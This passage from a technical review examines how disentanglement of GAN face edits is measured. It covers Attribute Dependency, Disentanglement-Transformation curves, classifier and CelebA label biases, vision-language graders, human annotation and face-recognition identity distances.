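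Dividing side effects by the target effect corrects for unequal step sizes only if the two grow in proportion. If an ageing edit adds glasses only beyond a certain age, a weak direction can appear less entangled than a strong one because its step was too short to reach that age. Later work therefore compares directions at equal target change.

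## Comparing directions at the same amount of target change

A direction that barely changes the image tends to look disentangled because it barely changes any non-target attribute. Suppose one unit of edit strength along direction A raises the glasses logit by 2 standard deviations and the age logit by 0.6, while one unit along direction B raises them by 0.5 and 0.3. At equal edit strength, B has half the side effect of A. But adding glasses to the same degree takes four units along B, which raises the age logit by 1.2, twice as much as A does.

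Dividing the side effect by the target effect gives the right ranking here (0.3 for A, 0.6 for B), but it can fail when side effects grow faster than the target effect. *Exploring Gradient-based Multi-directional Controls in GANs* reports that straight-line age directions become heavily entangled with gender and glasses as the code moves further along them. It is safer to edit every face until the target attribute has changed by a set amount, then measure how much the other attributes have changed.

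### Attribute Dependency

Wu and colleagues turned this idea into a measure, Attribute Dependency (AD), which they compute as follows:

1. Generate 500,000 images and score each one on 31 attributes. Record the standard deviation, σ, of each attribute's logits.
2. Choose a target attribute, such as gray hair, and rank the images from the clearest presence of it to the clearest absence. Keep the images between the 50% and 75% points of the ranking, which show the attribute mildly or hardly at all.
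3. Choose a target change of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 standard deviations of the target logit.
4. For each image, search for the edit strength that produces this change, with a tolerance of 5% of σ. Drop the image if 20 attempts don't find it.
5. Score the edited image on the other 30 attributes, and divide each change in logit by that attribute's σ.
6. Average the results over 3,000 images, using the same images for every method.

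Step 2 leaves out the last quarter of the ranking because images with no trace of the attribute are less likely to look realistic after the edit.

Step 4 uses bisection to find the edit strength. It starts with a range from zero to some maximum strength and tries the midpoint. If the logit has moved too little, it keeps the upper half of the range; if the logit has moved too much, it keeps the lower half. Then it repeats. If the maximum is 10 and the right strength is 3.1, the search tries 5, 2.5, 3.75 and then 3.125. Bisection works if the target logit rises steadily with edit strength, which Wu and colleagues found to be nearly true as long as the images stay realistic. They set the maximum by hand, at a strength where almost every image shows the attribute strongly but still looks like a photograph.

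Twenty halvings shrink the range to about a millionth of its original width. If the search still hasn't succeeded by then, even the maximum edit probably produces too little change on that face.

There are two versions of the final score:

mean-AD = E[(1/k) Σᵢ Δlᵢ/σ(lᵢ)]

max-AD = E[maxᵢ Δlᵢ/σ(lᵢ)]

Here Δlᵢ is the change in the logit of attribute i, the sum and the maximum run over the k non-target attributes (30 in this case), and E is the average over images. Lower scores are better. Dividing by σ puts the attributes on a common scale, since a logit change of 1 is small for a classifier whose outputs have a standard deviation of 5 but large for one with a standard deviation of 0.5.

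Mean-AD and max-AD can give very different scores for the same edit. An edit that shifts one attribute by 3σ and leaves the other 29 alone has a mean-AD of 0.1, and so does an edit that shifts all 30 by 0.1σ. Their max-AD scores are 3 and 0.1. Most people would call the first edit entangled and might not notice the second. Adding irrelevant attributes to the list also doesn't lower max-AD. However, max-AD is more sensitive to noise, because the largest of 30 noisy numbers tends to be large even when the edit has done nothing.

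Wu and colleagues included a control with a target change of zero. StyleGAN2 takes random noise at each layer as well as style values, and the noise determines fine texture. For the control, they kept each image's style values and drew new noise, which gives the same face with slightly different hair, skin and background. Ideally the classifiers would return the same logits for both images, but in practice the logits differ a little. A perfectly disentangled edit would therefore score roughly the same AD as the control, and a gap between two methods means little if it is small compared with that score. The control can't reveal systematic mistakes, such as a lipstick classifier that misses lipstick on men.

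### StyleSpace, GANSpace and InterFaceGAN compared

Wu and colleagues used AD to compare their single StyleSpace channels with directions from GANSpace and InterFaceGAN on gender, gray hair and lipstick. The StyleSpace channels had the lowest mean-AD for all three attributes at every amount of target change, and Wu and colleagues found lower max-AD scores as well. (They also had the smallest identity change at matched strength.)

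The example images fit the scores. Wu and colleagues made them at a target change of 1.5σ, beyond the range they measured, to make the differences easier to see. InterFaceGAN's gray hair edit added wrinkles, and its lipstick edit sometimes turned the face into a different person's. GANSpace's gray hair edit aged the rest of the face, and its lipstick edit changed the lightness of the skin. The StyleSpace gender edit did not change the hairstyle.

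This is good evidence for those three attributes, which Wu and colleagues chose because all three methods had a direction for them, but not for every attribute. They had looked for single-channel controls for 26 attributes and found disentangled ones for only 16. The other 10 included "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". Wrinkles, glasses and gray hair each had their own channel, but changing age as a whole requires changing several channels at once.

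Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) ran into this limit in *SC2GAN* when they compared editing methods on the same generator. They had to use white hair as a stand-in for age in StyleSpace, and they found that StyleSpace's gender channel could make faces only slightly more feminine.

AD does not penalise this kind of failure. The 3,000 images are ones on which every method reached the target change, so a face that one method cannot edit is excluded for all of them. That keeps the comparison fair on the remaining faces. But Evirgen and Chen count a direction as entangled if it works only on some faces, so a direction could be badly entangled by their definition and still have an excellent AD. Reporting the share of faces that each method failed to edit would show these failures.

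### Do opposite side effects cancel?

Wu and colleagues printed the formulas above without absolute value signs, so opposite changes could cancel, as they can in re-scoring averages. If a gray hair edit changes the age logit by +0.6σ on one face and −0.6σ on another, the average change is 0 with the signs kept and 0.6σ with absolute values. Changes can also cancel within a single face when one attribute rises and another falls.

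The signed reading makes even less sense for max-AD. In these classifiers, a negative logit means that the attribute is present, so the largest signed change would belong to whichever attribute the edit removed most. An edit could add glasses to every face without raising the score.

So Wu and colleagues probably used absolute values. Their plot of mean-AD also hints at this. Its horizontal axis starts at the zero-change control, where signed noise should average to about zero, but the marks on its vertical axis run from 0.15 to 0.60. The absolute values of the noise would not average to zero. If the noise in each normalised logit is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, its mean absolute value is about 0.08.

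The instructions for their public code explain how to compute DCI scores and find channels, but not how to compute AD. The main folder has a script named for DCI but none named for AD.

Among later papers, Chen and colleagues say they take absolute changes, while *Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels*, a 2023 paper on StyleGAN editing, prints the formula without absolute value signs, as Wu and colleagues did. Anyone comparing AD figures from different papers has to check first whether each one uses absolute changes.

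Because the scores use absolute values, subtracting the zero-change control's score from every other score overcorrects. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 0.08 to the score of an attribute that hasn't changed, but almost nothing to the score of one that has changed by 0.5, because positive and negative errors then cancel.

### The Disentanglement-Transformation curve

Han and colleagues match edits by how many faces have changed instead of how far each face has moved. The areas given earlier, 0.866 for fixed directions and 0.903 for partly face-specific ones, come from their measure, the Disentanglement-Transformation curve.

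They edit a set of random faces in steps of 0.1. After each step they record p, the share of faces whose target label is now the intended one, and q, the share whose label for the preserved attribute hasn't changed. They plot q against p at 20 points and compute the area under the curve. For example, a curve through (0, 1), (0.5, 0.96) and (1, 0.80) has an area of 0.49 + 0.44 = 0.93. They repeat this for every pair of attributes drawn from expression, age, gender and glasses, and average the areas.

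This comparison gives a weak direction no advantage. It needs more steps to flip half the faces, but at p = 0.5 both directions being compared have flipped half. The curve also covers long edits, up to the point where nearly every face has flipped, whereas Wu and colleagues stopped measuring at 1σ.

Han and colleagues tried 25 mixtures of fixed and face-specific directions. These are the areas for six of them:

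| Direction for the target attribute | Fixed direction for the preserved attribute | Face-specific direction for the preserved attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.866 | 0.900 |
| 75% fixed, 25% face-specific | 0.874 | 0.9025 |
| Face-specific | 0.830 | 0.839 |

If the curves run the full width of the plot, the area is the average share of faces that keep the other attribute. An increase in area from 0.866 to 0.9025 then means the average share that loses it falls by about a quarter, from 13.4% to 9.75%.

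The bottom row shows a drawback of making everything face-specific. Han and colleagues found that without the fixed direction, their edits often failed to change the target attribute. They suggest that a fixed direction is less noisy because it pools information from many faces.

They chose the best mixture by its area, so comparing methods by area alone slightly favors it. They also asked 100 participants to each look at 18 sets of edited faces and pick every result that looked natural, changed the target attribute well and preserved the other one. The participants picked 70% of the edits made with the best mixture, 62% of InterFaceGAN's and 35% of GANSpace's. The gap was widest for some of the harder pairs. When the edit had to change gender and keep the expression, they picked 76% of the best mixture's edits and 52% of InterFaceGAN's.

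The curve's main drawback is that it counts labels. If an edit moves the glasses logit from −6 to −1, on a classifier where positive means glasses, the label doesn't change and the curve records no side effect, although faint frames may have appeared. If a face starts at −0.1, noise can flip its label. AD has neither problem because it uses the size of the logit change.

The curve also compares methods at the same fraction of faces flipped, not on the same individual faces. Two methods that have each flipped half the faces may have flipped different halves, and one half may be easier to edit. But faces that a method can't edit stay in the sample, so if a direction never flips more than 70% of faces, its curve visibly stops at p = 0.7.

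### Later versions of Attribute Dependency

Bisection takes a lot of computation because every face needs several rounds of generating and scoring for each amount of target change. Later papers have mostly looked for ways to account for edit strength with less computation.

*Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels* (2023) divides the target change by the average non-target change because both depend on edit strength as well as direction. This is the inverse of Doubinsky and colleagues' ratio, so higher is better, and it has the same weakness.

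Noise adds another problem if the non-target changes are absolute values. With a noise level of 0.08, a perfect direction has a ratio of about 3 at a target change of 0.25σ and 12.5 at 1σ. The weaker edit therefore looks more entangled, which is the reverse of the usual bias. The paper's samples are also small, with 20 to 50 positive images for each attribute.

Chen and colleagues start from faces near the classifier's decision boundary for the target attribute, take nine steps of fixed size, and record the target change and the average absolute non-target change at every step. They then group the points by target change into bins 0.25σ wide, up to 2σ, and plot the average of each bin. This method requires no search, and the plot extends to twice the target change of Wu and colleagues' plot.

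The matching is looser, though. One method may reach a given bin mostly with faces that are easy to edit, and another with faces that are hard. Changes of 0.26σ and 0.49σ also count as the same because they fall in one bin. This probably matters little when the gap between two methods is large, but binning would not be the right test when the gap is small.

Chen and colleagues used this version of AD to test a way of rebalancing the sample that a direction is fitted to. They made faces with rare combinations, such as old people without glasses, by editing ordinary faces in only a few layers of W+ and then searching for codes in W that reproduce the results. Adding these codes to the sample and refitting lowered the AD of both InterFaceGAN and a gradient-based method for every attribute they tested. When they instead drew a balanced sample from the generator's faces, the resulting edit made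 the image unnaturally dark. AD doesn't measure that kind of damage unless it changes a classifier's output.

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PREIM3D*, apply AD to 3D-aware generators, which can show the same head from different camera angles. They edited 300 celebrity photographs and reported the target change next to the AD, both in standard deviations:

| Method | Target change, age | AD, age | Target change, smile | AD, smile |
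|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDE-3D | 1.35 | 1.04 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| 3D-Inv | 1.41 | 0.94 | 1.49 | 0.56 |
| Pixel2NeRF | 1.42 | 1.23 | 1.47 | 0.57 |
| PREIM3D | 1.51 | 0.82 | 1.54 | 0.49 |

The methods changed the target by different amounts, but PREIM3D has the largest target change and the lowest AD in both cases, so weak edits can't explain its lead. The order of the other methods is less certain. On smile, Pixel2NeRF has a slightly higher AD than IDE-3D, but it also changed the smile more, and its AD divided by target change is slightly lower (0.39 against 0.40).

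These methods also differ in how they invert a photograph, which can affect both columns. A second experiment avoids this by using the same inversion method throughout and changing only the codes used to fit the directions. PREIM3D's average AD over age, smile and glasses was 0.81 with codes from generated faces and 0.60 with codes from inverted photographs, while the target change rose from 1.49 to 1.56. Li and colleagues also varied the edit strength and plotted AD against target change for five more attributes, which is close to what Wu and colleagues did.

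However, Li and colleagues took σ from real celebrity photographs instead of generated faces. A different σ changes every AD score, so their figures are not comparable with those of Wu and colleagues.

### What recent papers report

Of two recent papers on StyleGAN editing, neither uses AD or reports matching the amount of target change. Two papers are too few to establish what the whole field does, but they show how easily the old problem can return.

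*Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints*, from December 2025, adds bangs to faces with an editing factor of 3.0 for both its own method and the baseline. It uses no attribute classifiers. Its main evidence of disentanglement is that its update to the latent code is shorter than the baseline's, with a length of 13.20 instead of 23.10. But multiplying the baseline's update by 0.57 would shorten it just as much without making its direction any less entangled.

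The paper also reports almost no change in the layers it associates with gender and makeup, but its method sets the update in those layers to zero, which guarantees this result. The example images look better, with less unwanted makeup on the men. Re-scoring the images at equal amounts of added bangs would show how much of the improvement comes from choosing better layers and how much from making a smaller edit.

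*MD-Face* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports four measures: the accuracy of the target edit, an identity score, and two measures of image quality, FID and LPIPS. FID compares the statistics of two sets of images. LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look. If one of them is the unedited face, an edit that does nothing gets a perfect score of 0.

Reporting accuracy next to identity at least lets readers spot a weak edit. For gender in StyleGAN, MD-Face has both higher accuracy than InterFaceGAN (0.83 against 0.71) and a better identity score (0.81 against 0.57), so a weaker edit would not explain the identity gain. For age, MD-Face has the better identity score (0.83 against 0.63) but lower accuracy (0.71 against 0.78), as would be expected if it had simply aged the faces less. Only a comparison at equal accuracy could rule this out.

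## How far the attribute classifiers can be trusted

The attribute classifiers used in these comparisons make some systematic mistakes. While developing Attribute Dependency (AD), Wu and colleagues found that their lipstick classifier typically detected lipstick on women but might miss it on men, and that their gray hair classifier detected gray hair on men but might miss it on women. They suspect that the classifiers learned correlations in the training photographs. If nearly everyone wearing lipstick in those photographs is a woman, a network can do well in training by using a feminine face as evidence of lipstick.

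### False side effects and hidden ones

Suppose a lipstick classifier's logit equals 3 times the amount of lipstick plus 3 times the femininity of the face, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An edit that turns a woman into a man and leaves the lips unchanged lowers the logit by 3, so re-scoring shows a large side effect on lipstick that isn't in the image. If the edit also adds full lipstick to bare lips, the two changes cancel, and re-scoring shows no side effect on lipstick even though there is one.

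An attribute classifier can easily learn to respond to the wrong attribute. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* describes an age classifier trained on 10,000 CelebA photographs of young people with bangs, 10,000 of older people without bangs, and only 100 each of young people without bangs and older people with them. When the researchers edited generated faces one attribute at a time, changing the bangs moved this classifier's age score more than any other edit. Classifiers trained on CelebA without a deliberate imbalance had similar faults. Shortening the hair made an age classifier more likely to label the face as old, and changing the eyebrows was an effective way to flip an eyeglasses classifier's prediction.

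Accuracy on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to these faults. The same paper searched for combinations of edits that would flip an age classifier, then retrained the classifier on the results. Its accuracy on CelebA barely moved, from 86.1% to 86.3%, but the share of such edits that flipped it fell from 91% to 4%. (The search looked for the worst cases, so 91% is not the error rate on a typical edit.)

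These tests use StyleGAN edits to find faults in classifiers, which is circular when re-scoring uses classifiers to find faults in StyleGAN edits. If shortening the hair really did age the face, the age classifier was right. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) avoided the problem by having people label the edited faces. Judged against those labels, two gender classifiers, one of them trained on CelebA, made more errors on women with short hair than on women with long hair. A classifier can therefore report a change of gender after a hair edit when people see none.

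A classifier's score for an attribute may also change because something hides that part of the face. *Interactively Assessing Disentanglement in GANs* (Jeong, Liu and Berger, 2022) describes a smile direction that usually raised the score for bags under the eyes. On a few faces the score fell, and the images showed that the edit had added glasses. The bags were probably still there but hidden by the glasses.

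### What logit changes can correct

Wu and colleagues address this by recording only how much the logit changes, regardless of whether the classifier detects the attribute. In the example above, the logit for a man is always 3 lower than for a woman with the same lipstick. Subtracting the logit before the edit from the logit after it removes this offset, so going from light to heavy lipstick produces the same change on either face.

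But the offset cancels only if the edit doesn't change gender. If it does, the false change of 3 logits remains. The remedy therefore fails on edits entangled with the attribute that biases the classifier, which are among the most important to measure. It also assumes that the classifier responds as strongly to lipstick on men as on women. As support, Wu and colleagues show example faces on which the logit changes steadily as the lipstick or gray hair fades, but they don't report a correlation.

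The bias probably distorts the AD scores more than it distorts the paper's ranking of methods. In the gender comparison, every method had to change the gender logit by the same amount, so a false lipstick effect should have raised all the scores similarly. The bias could still favour one method if, for example, one changed gender through makeup and another through the jaw.

Using logits avoids the saturation of probabilities, which can make an edit look clean merely because the classifier was already sure about most of the faces. But a classifier is trained to get the label right, which doesn't guarantee that twice the logit change means twice as much visible lipstick.

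Neither kind of score is reliable on badly distorted images. Wu and colleagues warn that classifiers give unexpected predictions when an edit is too strong, so they limited edit strength. Balakrishnan and colleagues had people rate how fake each image looked and removed the worst ones. After also removing faces with ambiguous gender, skin colour or hair length, they had 5,713 of their 8,000 edited images left.

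### Errors in the CelebA labels

A classifier can also be wrong because its training labels were wrong. The creators of CelebA say only that a professional labelling company annotated the images. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, checked the labels in three ways:

- Two people independently labelled 1,000 CelebA images for all 40 attributes.
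- The researchers found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in CelebA and counted how often the original labels contradicted each other.
- For the 12 attributes on which the two people agreed at least 95% of the time, two annotators settled on correct labels for a larger sample and compared them with the originals.

The table gives the results for some of the attributes that matter most in this literature.

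| Attribute | Disagreements between two people (of 1,000) | Contradictory duplicates (of 5,068) | Wrong when labelled present | Wrong when labelled absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 10 | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Male | 23 | 12 | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Gray hair | 37 | 49 | 17.0% | 3.8% |
| Mouth slightly open | 17 | 178 | 1.6% | 20.9% |
| Lipstick | 133 | 159 | not checked | not checked |
| Smiling | 141 | 196 | not checked | not checked |
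| Young | 169 | 190 | not checked | not checked |
| Pointy nose | 490 | 860 | not checked | not checked |

Glasses are about as well defined as a facial attribute can be. Two people disagreed about them only three times, each time over someone with glasses pushed up on their head. Age is much less certain, and the same two people disagreed about "young" on one face in six. On pointy noses, they agreed about as often as they would by chance. Averaging side effects over 30 attributes gives all of these equal weight.

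Some of the recorded errors may not be real. Wu, Bezold and colleagues judged over half the "wearing necklace" labels wrong, but they looked at cropped faces, and the original annotators may have seen the whole photograph. But other checks also found many errors. *MAAD-Face* (2020) puts the accuracy of CelebA's labels at 85%. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) reports mistakes in 15 of 100 random images checked on just five attributes, including glasses and smiling.

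Random label errors would mostly make a classifier less precise. Errors that depend on another attribute are worse, because they teach the classifier to confuse the two attributes. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) reports that errors in the mouth-open labels are correlated with smiling, high cheekbones and blur. A classifier trained on those labels may therefore respond to a smile as well as to an open mouth, and re-scoring would then overstate how much a smile edit changed the mouth.

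Wu, Bezold and colleagues corrected the mouth-open labels to test how these errors affect a classifier. Four types of network trained on the original labels each matched about 94% of the original test labels, but only 85% to 86% of the corrected ones. Networks trained on the corrected labels reached over 95%. The researchers also mapped which parts of the face affected the score in one type of network. It relied on the mouth region after training on the corrected labels, but had no clear focus there after training on the originals. A classifier with a published accuracy of 94% can therefore have learned something other than whether the mouth is open.

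### Changes nobody labelled

Even perfect classifiers would miss changes to attributes they weren't trained to detect, and CelebA's list of attributes leaves out features such as the distance between the eyes and the shape of the ears. If an edit changes one of these, AD rises only if the output of a classifier for some other attribute also changes.

The list of attributes is often shorter in practice. Wu and colleagues dropped nine attributes, including pale skin, so their comparison had no classifier for the change in skin lightness that they could see in GANSpace's lipstick edit.

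Jeong and colleagues looked in the generator's own feature maps for changes outside the classifiers' attribute list. For each face, they recorded how these features changed at every step of an edit, then plotted the faces so that those with similar changes appeared close together. A separate cluster suggests that the edit affects those faces differently, even if no classifier measures the difference. For an age direction, the plot showed two groups of faces that differed in artefacts around the eyes and mouth. Someone still has to look at the images to find out what a cluster means, and a side effect that occurs on every face may not produce a separate cluster. The plot is therefore more useful for deciding which images to inspect than for scoring a direction.

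### Finding and grading a direction with the same classifier

An error in a classifier matters more when the classifier is used both to find a direction and to score its edits. If an eyeglasses classifier also responds to bushy eyebrows, a direction fitted to its scores will tend to thicken the eyebrows as it adds glasses. When the same classifier scores the edit, the thicker eyebrows count towards the target effect, so the edit reaches its target score with fainter glasses than it should.

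Wu and colleagues' comparison is partly circular in this way. They used the same classifiers to compute AD and to pick, for each attribute, the 1,000 example images from which they identified its StyleSpace channels. They also checked the channels by eye and found that 10 to 30 examples were usually enough, so the channels probably don't depend heavily on the classifiers' finer errors. The comparison is least fair to GANSpace, the only one of the three methods that used no classifier to find its directions.

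Han and colleagues edited the faces by following the gradients of ResNet-18 networks and scored the results with ResNet-50 networks, which have more layers. Scoring with a different network is sensible, because following a network's gradient can raise its score without visibly changing the attribute, and a second network is less likely to respond to such edits. But it offers little protection against labeling errors if both networks learned from the same labels. Han and colleagues trained the ResNet-18s on CelebA. They don't name the training set for the ResNet-50s, though CelebA is the most likely choice.

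The mouth-open experiment gives a rough idea of how independent two such networks are. Each of the four types of network matched the original labels on about 94% of the test images, so any two of them must have agreed on at least 88%. Each was wrong on about 15% of the images according to the corrected labels. If their errors were independent, two networks would both be wrong on 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2% of images, and would agree on only about 75%. To agree on 88%, they must both be wrong on at least 9%. Any two networks therefore shared at least three-fifths of their errors, despite their different architectures.

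The mouth-open labels are unusually bad, so this probably overstates the problem for glasses. The risk is greater for age, because its labels are less certain. Han and colleagues' age classifier also missed 14% of the faces labelled positive, while their glasses classifier missed 7%. Their 100-participant study is better evidence that their edits improved on InterFaceGAN's than a second network would be, because the participants had not learned from CelebA's labels.

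Oldfield and colleagues avoided the direct overlap by scoring with a commercial service, but a service with undisclosed training data may have learned the same correlations from other photographs.

### Vision-language models as graders

Vision-language models, which learn from images and text, don't need CelebA's labels or its list of attributes. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* re-scored edited faces with one of these models, CLIP, and found that each edit mostly changed the intended attribute. But CLIP had also helped choose the editing directions, and the search penalized changes in CLIP's output on the attribute that was supposed to stay fixed. This makes the test more circular than Han and colleagues' test. The paper also explicitly assumes that CLIP is unbiased.

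That presumption looks doubtful. *EquiSteer* (2026) compares several graders on 600 generated images. On race, which had five categories, CLIP agreed with people on only about 50% to 55% of images, while the two human annotators agreed with each other on about 79%. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, agreed with one annotator on about 95% of images and with the other on 83% to 86%. On gender and glasses, GPT-4o agreed with each annotator on at least 97.8% of images.

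*EquiSteer* concludes that GPT-4o is a reasonable substitute for human labels on this task. That seems right for deciding whether a face has glasses, but measuring entanglement requires detecting small changes between two versions of a face. A grader could label every image's age group correctly and still miss an edit that aged the face by five years, if both versions fell in the same group.

These models also seem weakest on the attributes that CelebA covers worst. *FaceBench* (2025) tested multimodal models on 39 groups of facial attributes. Several models scored 100% on face masks, while one scored 22% on lips, and performance varied more on eyebrows, noses and lips than on accessories. Being able to ask about any feature is of limited use if the answers about some features are unreliable. Newer models may do better, but they would need testing on small changes to the same face.

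Another difficulty is recognising when an attribute can't be determined from the image, as when glasses hide the skin under the eyes. Shukla and Sonalkar (2026) found this problem with clothing in *Zero-Shot Product Attribute Labeling with Vision-Language Models*. On average, models scored 70.8% at classifying attributes that could be determined but only 34.1% at recognising attributes that did not apply. Faces may be easier, but a grader for edited faces should at least have "can't tell" as an option.

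Huang, Song and Chen (2026) ran the closest test of these models as judges of edits in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*. They added 13 kinds of cue that should not affect a judgement of the edit to 1,196 edited images, after checking that the cues left the quality of the requested edit unchanged. They also measured how much each judge's answers varied when nothing relevant had changed, much as Wu and colleagues did with their zero-change control. The cues shifted all five judges' answers by more than this variation. The judges rated whole edits, not single attributes, but the result is a good reason to include the same control whenever a vision-language model does the re-scoring.

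People can correct some of the mistakes without checking every image. *Human-Corrected Labels Learning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sends an image to a person only when vision-language models label it differently. This method can't catch an error that the models share.

### Reference faces from another generator

An edited face can also be compared with a picture of what it should have looked like. In *Towards Quantitative Evaluation Metrics for Image Editing Approaches*, Cohen Hochberg, Anschel and colleagues made such pictures with GAN-Control, a generator built to change one attribute at a time. For each invented person, it produced a series of faces that differed in pose, smile or age. The researchers gave the neutral face to the editing method under test, matched each edited image to the GAN-Control face with the same amount of the attribute, and used a neural network to measure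 how different the two looked.

This method can detect changes that nobody has named, because any visible difference may raise the distance. To test this, the researchers deliberately entangled an editing method by adding increasingly large steps along unrelated directions. The distance rose as the steps grew.

However, the reference is imperfect. GAN-Control also has some entanglement, and a 20-year-old could look many different ways at 40, so even a flawless ageing edit would differ from the reference. The matching also relies on an attribute classifier, which brings back some of the errors the method was meant to avoid.

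Cohen Hochberg and colleagues compared their rankings of three methods with human choices and found agreement of 85% for pose, 80% for age and 87% for smile. Those figures cover only the images on which the human choice was clear, about 300 to 400 of the 1,000 in each experiment. The participants were judging which image of the person was most realistic, which is a broader question than whether anything unintended had changed.

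### Asking people

Balakrishnan and colleagues used human annotators instead of classifiers because any classifier bias from correlated attributes would carry over into the editing directions. Annotators labelled 5,000 random StyleGAN2 faces, and the researchers fitted directions to those labels. The researchers then generated 1,000 sets of eight faces, one for each combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance, and had people label those too.

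For each of the 13,000 images, five people answered each of eight questions. Seven were about attributes, such as age, makeup and facial hair, and one was about whether the image looked fake. The 520,000 answers took about 10 hours to collect and, at 1.2 cents each, would have cost about $6,200.

The annotators' answers were fairly consistent, with a typical spread of about a tenth of the scale for most attributes. If their errors are independent, averaging five answers reduces the noise to about 0.045 of the scale per image. When 1,000 faces are compared before and after an edit, the noise in the average change is only about 0.002. Human labels can therefore reveal small average side effects, even though five answers may be too noisy to show how an edit changed a single face. Averaging does not remove a bias that the annotators share, such as guessing that anyone with gray hair is old.

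The labels also revealed failures that could not be seen from the directions alone. In one set, annotators labelled a face as male even though the edit was supposed to make it female. Lengthening a man's hair often also gave him a beard, which the researchers could account for in their analysis because the annotators had recorded facial hair.

Human annotators also label only the attributes they are asked about. After collecting all the labels, Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed that editing images of dark-skinned men to look like women tended to add earrings, which the annotators had not been asked about. A standard set of classifiers might have caught this, since CelebA has a label for earrings.

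## Evidence from face recognition: is it still the same person?

A face recognition network doesn't depend on a list of attributes, so several papers on GAN editing report identity similarity alongside their attribute scores. They treat high similarity as a sign that the edit didn't change the rest of the face.

### The identity check, step by step

1. Generate one face from the original code and another from the edited code.
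2. Run a face detector on both images and crop each one to the face.
3. Pass both crops through the recognition network to get two embeddings, u and v.
4. Compute the distance between u and v.
5. Average over many faces.

Wu and colleagues follow these steps with FaceNet, a standard recognition network, and use the Euclidean distance |u − v|. Shen and colleagues use a network with embeddings of 256 numbers and report the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. Doubinsky and colleagues use embeddings of 2,048 numbers and report the cosine similarity, so higher is better in their tables.

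If the embeddings have length 1, the two distances are closely related:

|u − v|² = 2 − 2 × (cosine similarity) = 2 × (cosine distance)

A cosine distance of 0.5 is then the same as a Euclidean distance of 1.

Interpreting these numbers requires knowing how far apart two ordinary photographs of the same person are. *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (Leroy, Mastropietro et al., 2025) reports this for a public set of photographs. For one version of ArcFace, another widely used recognition method, the average cosine distance was 0.29 between photographs of the same person and 1.00 between photographs of different people. For FaceNet, the average Euclidean distances were 0.67 and 1.38. The same-person averages include each photograph's zero distance from itself, so the true figures may be somewhat higher. An edit that moves an ArcFace embedding by a cosine distance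 of 0.1 therefore changes it less than taking another photograph of the person usually would.

### What recognition networks respond to

FaceNet trains on sets of three photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else. Training adjusts the network until the two photographs of the same person are closer to each other, by a fixed margin, than either is to the third. The labels identify only the person in each photograph. The network therefore learns to disregard whatever varies between photographs of one person, such as lighting, and to rely on whatever differs between people.

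Leroy and colleagues tested how far this holds for the 40 CelebA attributes, using 1,965 people with about 30 photographs each. For each attribute, they took one photograph per person and compared the distances between faces with the same label to the distances between faces with different labels. A bigger gap means the attribute shapes the embedding more. They also measured how often the attribute varies among photographs of the same person.

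Attributes that rarely vary within a person, such as being male or bald, tended to shape the embeddings most, while those that change often, such as smiling or having the mouth slightly open, tended to shape them least. For each of the five networks, the rank correlation between how much an attribute varies within a person and how much it influences the embeddings was between −0.57 and −0.66. An ageing edit that also makes a woman look like a man should therefore raise the identity distance a lot, but one that also opens the mouth may hardly affect it.

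A second experiment looked at what happens to one person's embedding as an attribute changes gradually. Leroy and colleagues generated faces with GAN-Control, varied one attribute at a time, and recorded the direction in which each embedding moved. They scaled these movements to length 1 and averaged

1 − v(e)ᵀv(e′)

over pairs of nearby embeddings e and e′, where v is the direction of movement. The result is 0 if neighbouring faces all move the same way, which suggests that the network has a consistent response to the attribute. Values near 1 mean that the movements have no common direction. By this measure, the networks were most sensitive to head angle and age and least sensitive to contrast and lighting. FaceNet was more sensitive than ArcFace to every attribute tested.

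In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) also edited generated faces, and found that pose and expression affected three recognition networks more than age and lighting did. The two papers agree about pose and lighting but not about age. The scaling to length 1 may explain the disagreement because it discards the size of each movement, and an embedding can move in a very consistent direction as a face ages without moving far. How far it moves also depends on how much the researchers aged the face, and no amount of ageing is obviously equivalent to a 30-degree turn of the head.

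### InterFaceGAN's identity distances

Shen and colleagues applied the identity check to the edits they had re-scored with attribute classifiers. The table gives identity distances, so higher numbers are worse.

| Edited attribute | Progressive GAN | StyleGAN, Z | StyleGAN, W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Smile | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Age | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Gender | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
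| Glasses | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

They conclude that gender affects identity most and smile least. This is true for Progressive GAN and for Z, but in W the pose edit has the largest distance. They also conclude that W preserves identity best, but pose is again an exception, since turning the head changed the embedding more in W than in Z.

For the other attributes, comparing Z and W gives fairly good evidence that entanglement raises the identity distance. The age, gender and glasses edits changed their target attributes by almost the same amount in the two spaces (0.56 and 0.54 for age, for example), so weaker edits can't explain the lower identity distances in W. But the side effects were smaller in W. Ageing a face shifted its gender score by 0.18 in Z but only 0.03 in W, and the identity distance fell from 0.47 to 0.28.

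Comparing different attributes within W gives a much less sensible result. Of the age, gender and glasses edits, the age edit had the largest side effect on the other two attributes, because it added glasses, yet it had the smallest identity distance. The gender edit had the largest distance, although it hardly changed age or glasses. Changing someone's apparent gender alters the embedding even if everything else stays fixed, and so does covering the eyes with glasses or turning the head. Shen and colleagues point out that large poses are a known obstacle to face recognition and that people wear glasses as a disguise. The distance combines this unavoidable change with any side effects, and the distance alone can't be used to separate them. It is therefore useful for comparing two ways of adding glasses but not for comparing a glasses edit with a smile edit.

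### Weaker edits and cleaner edits
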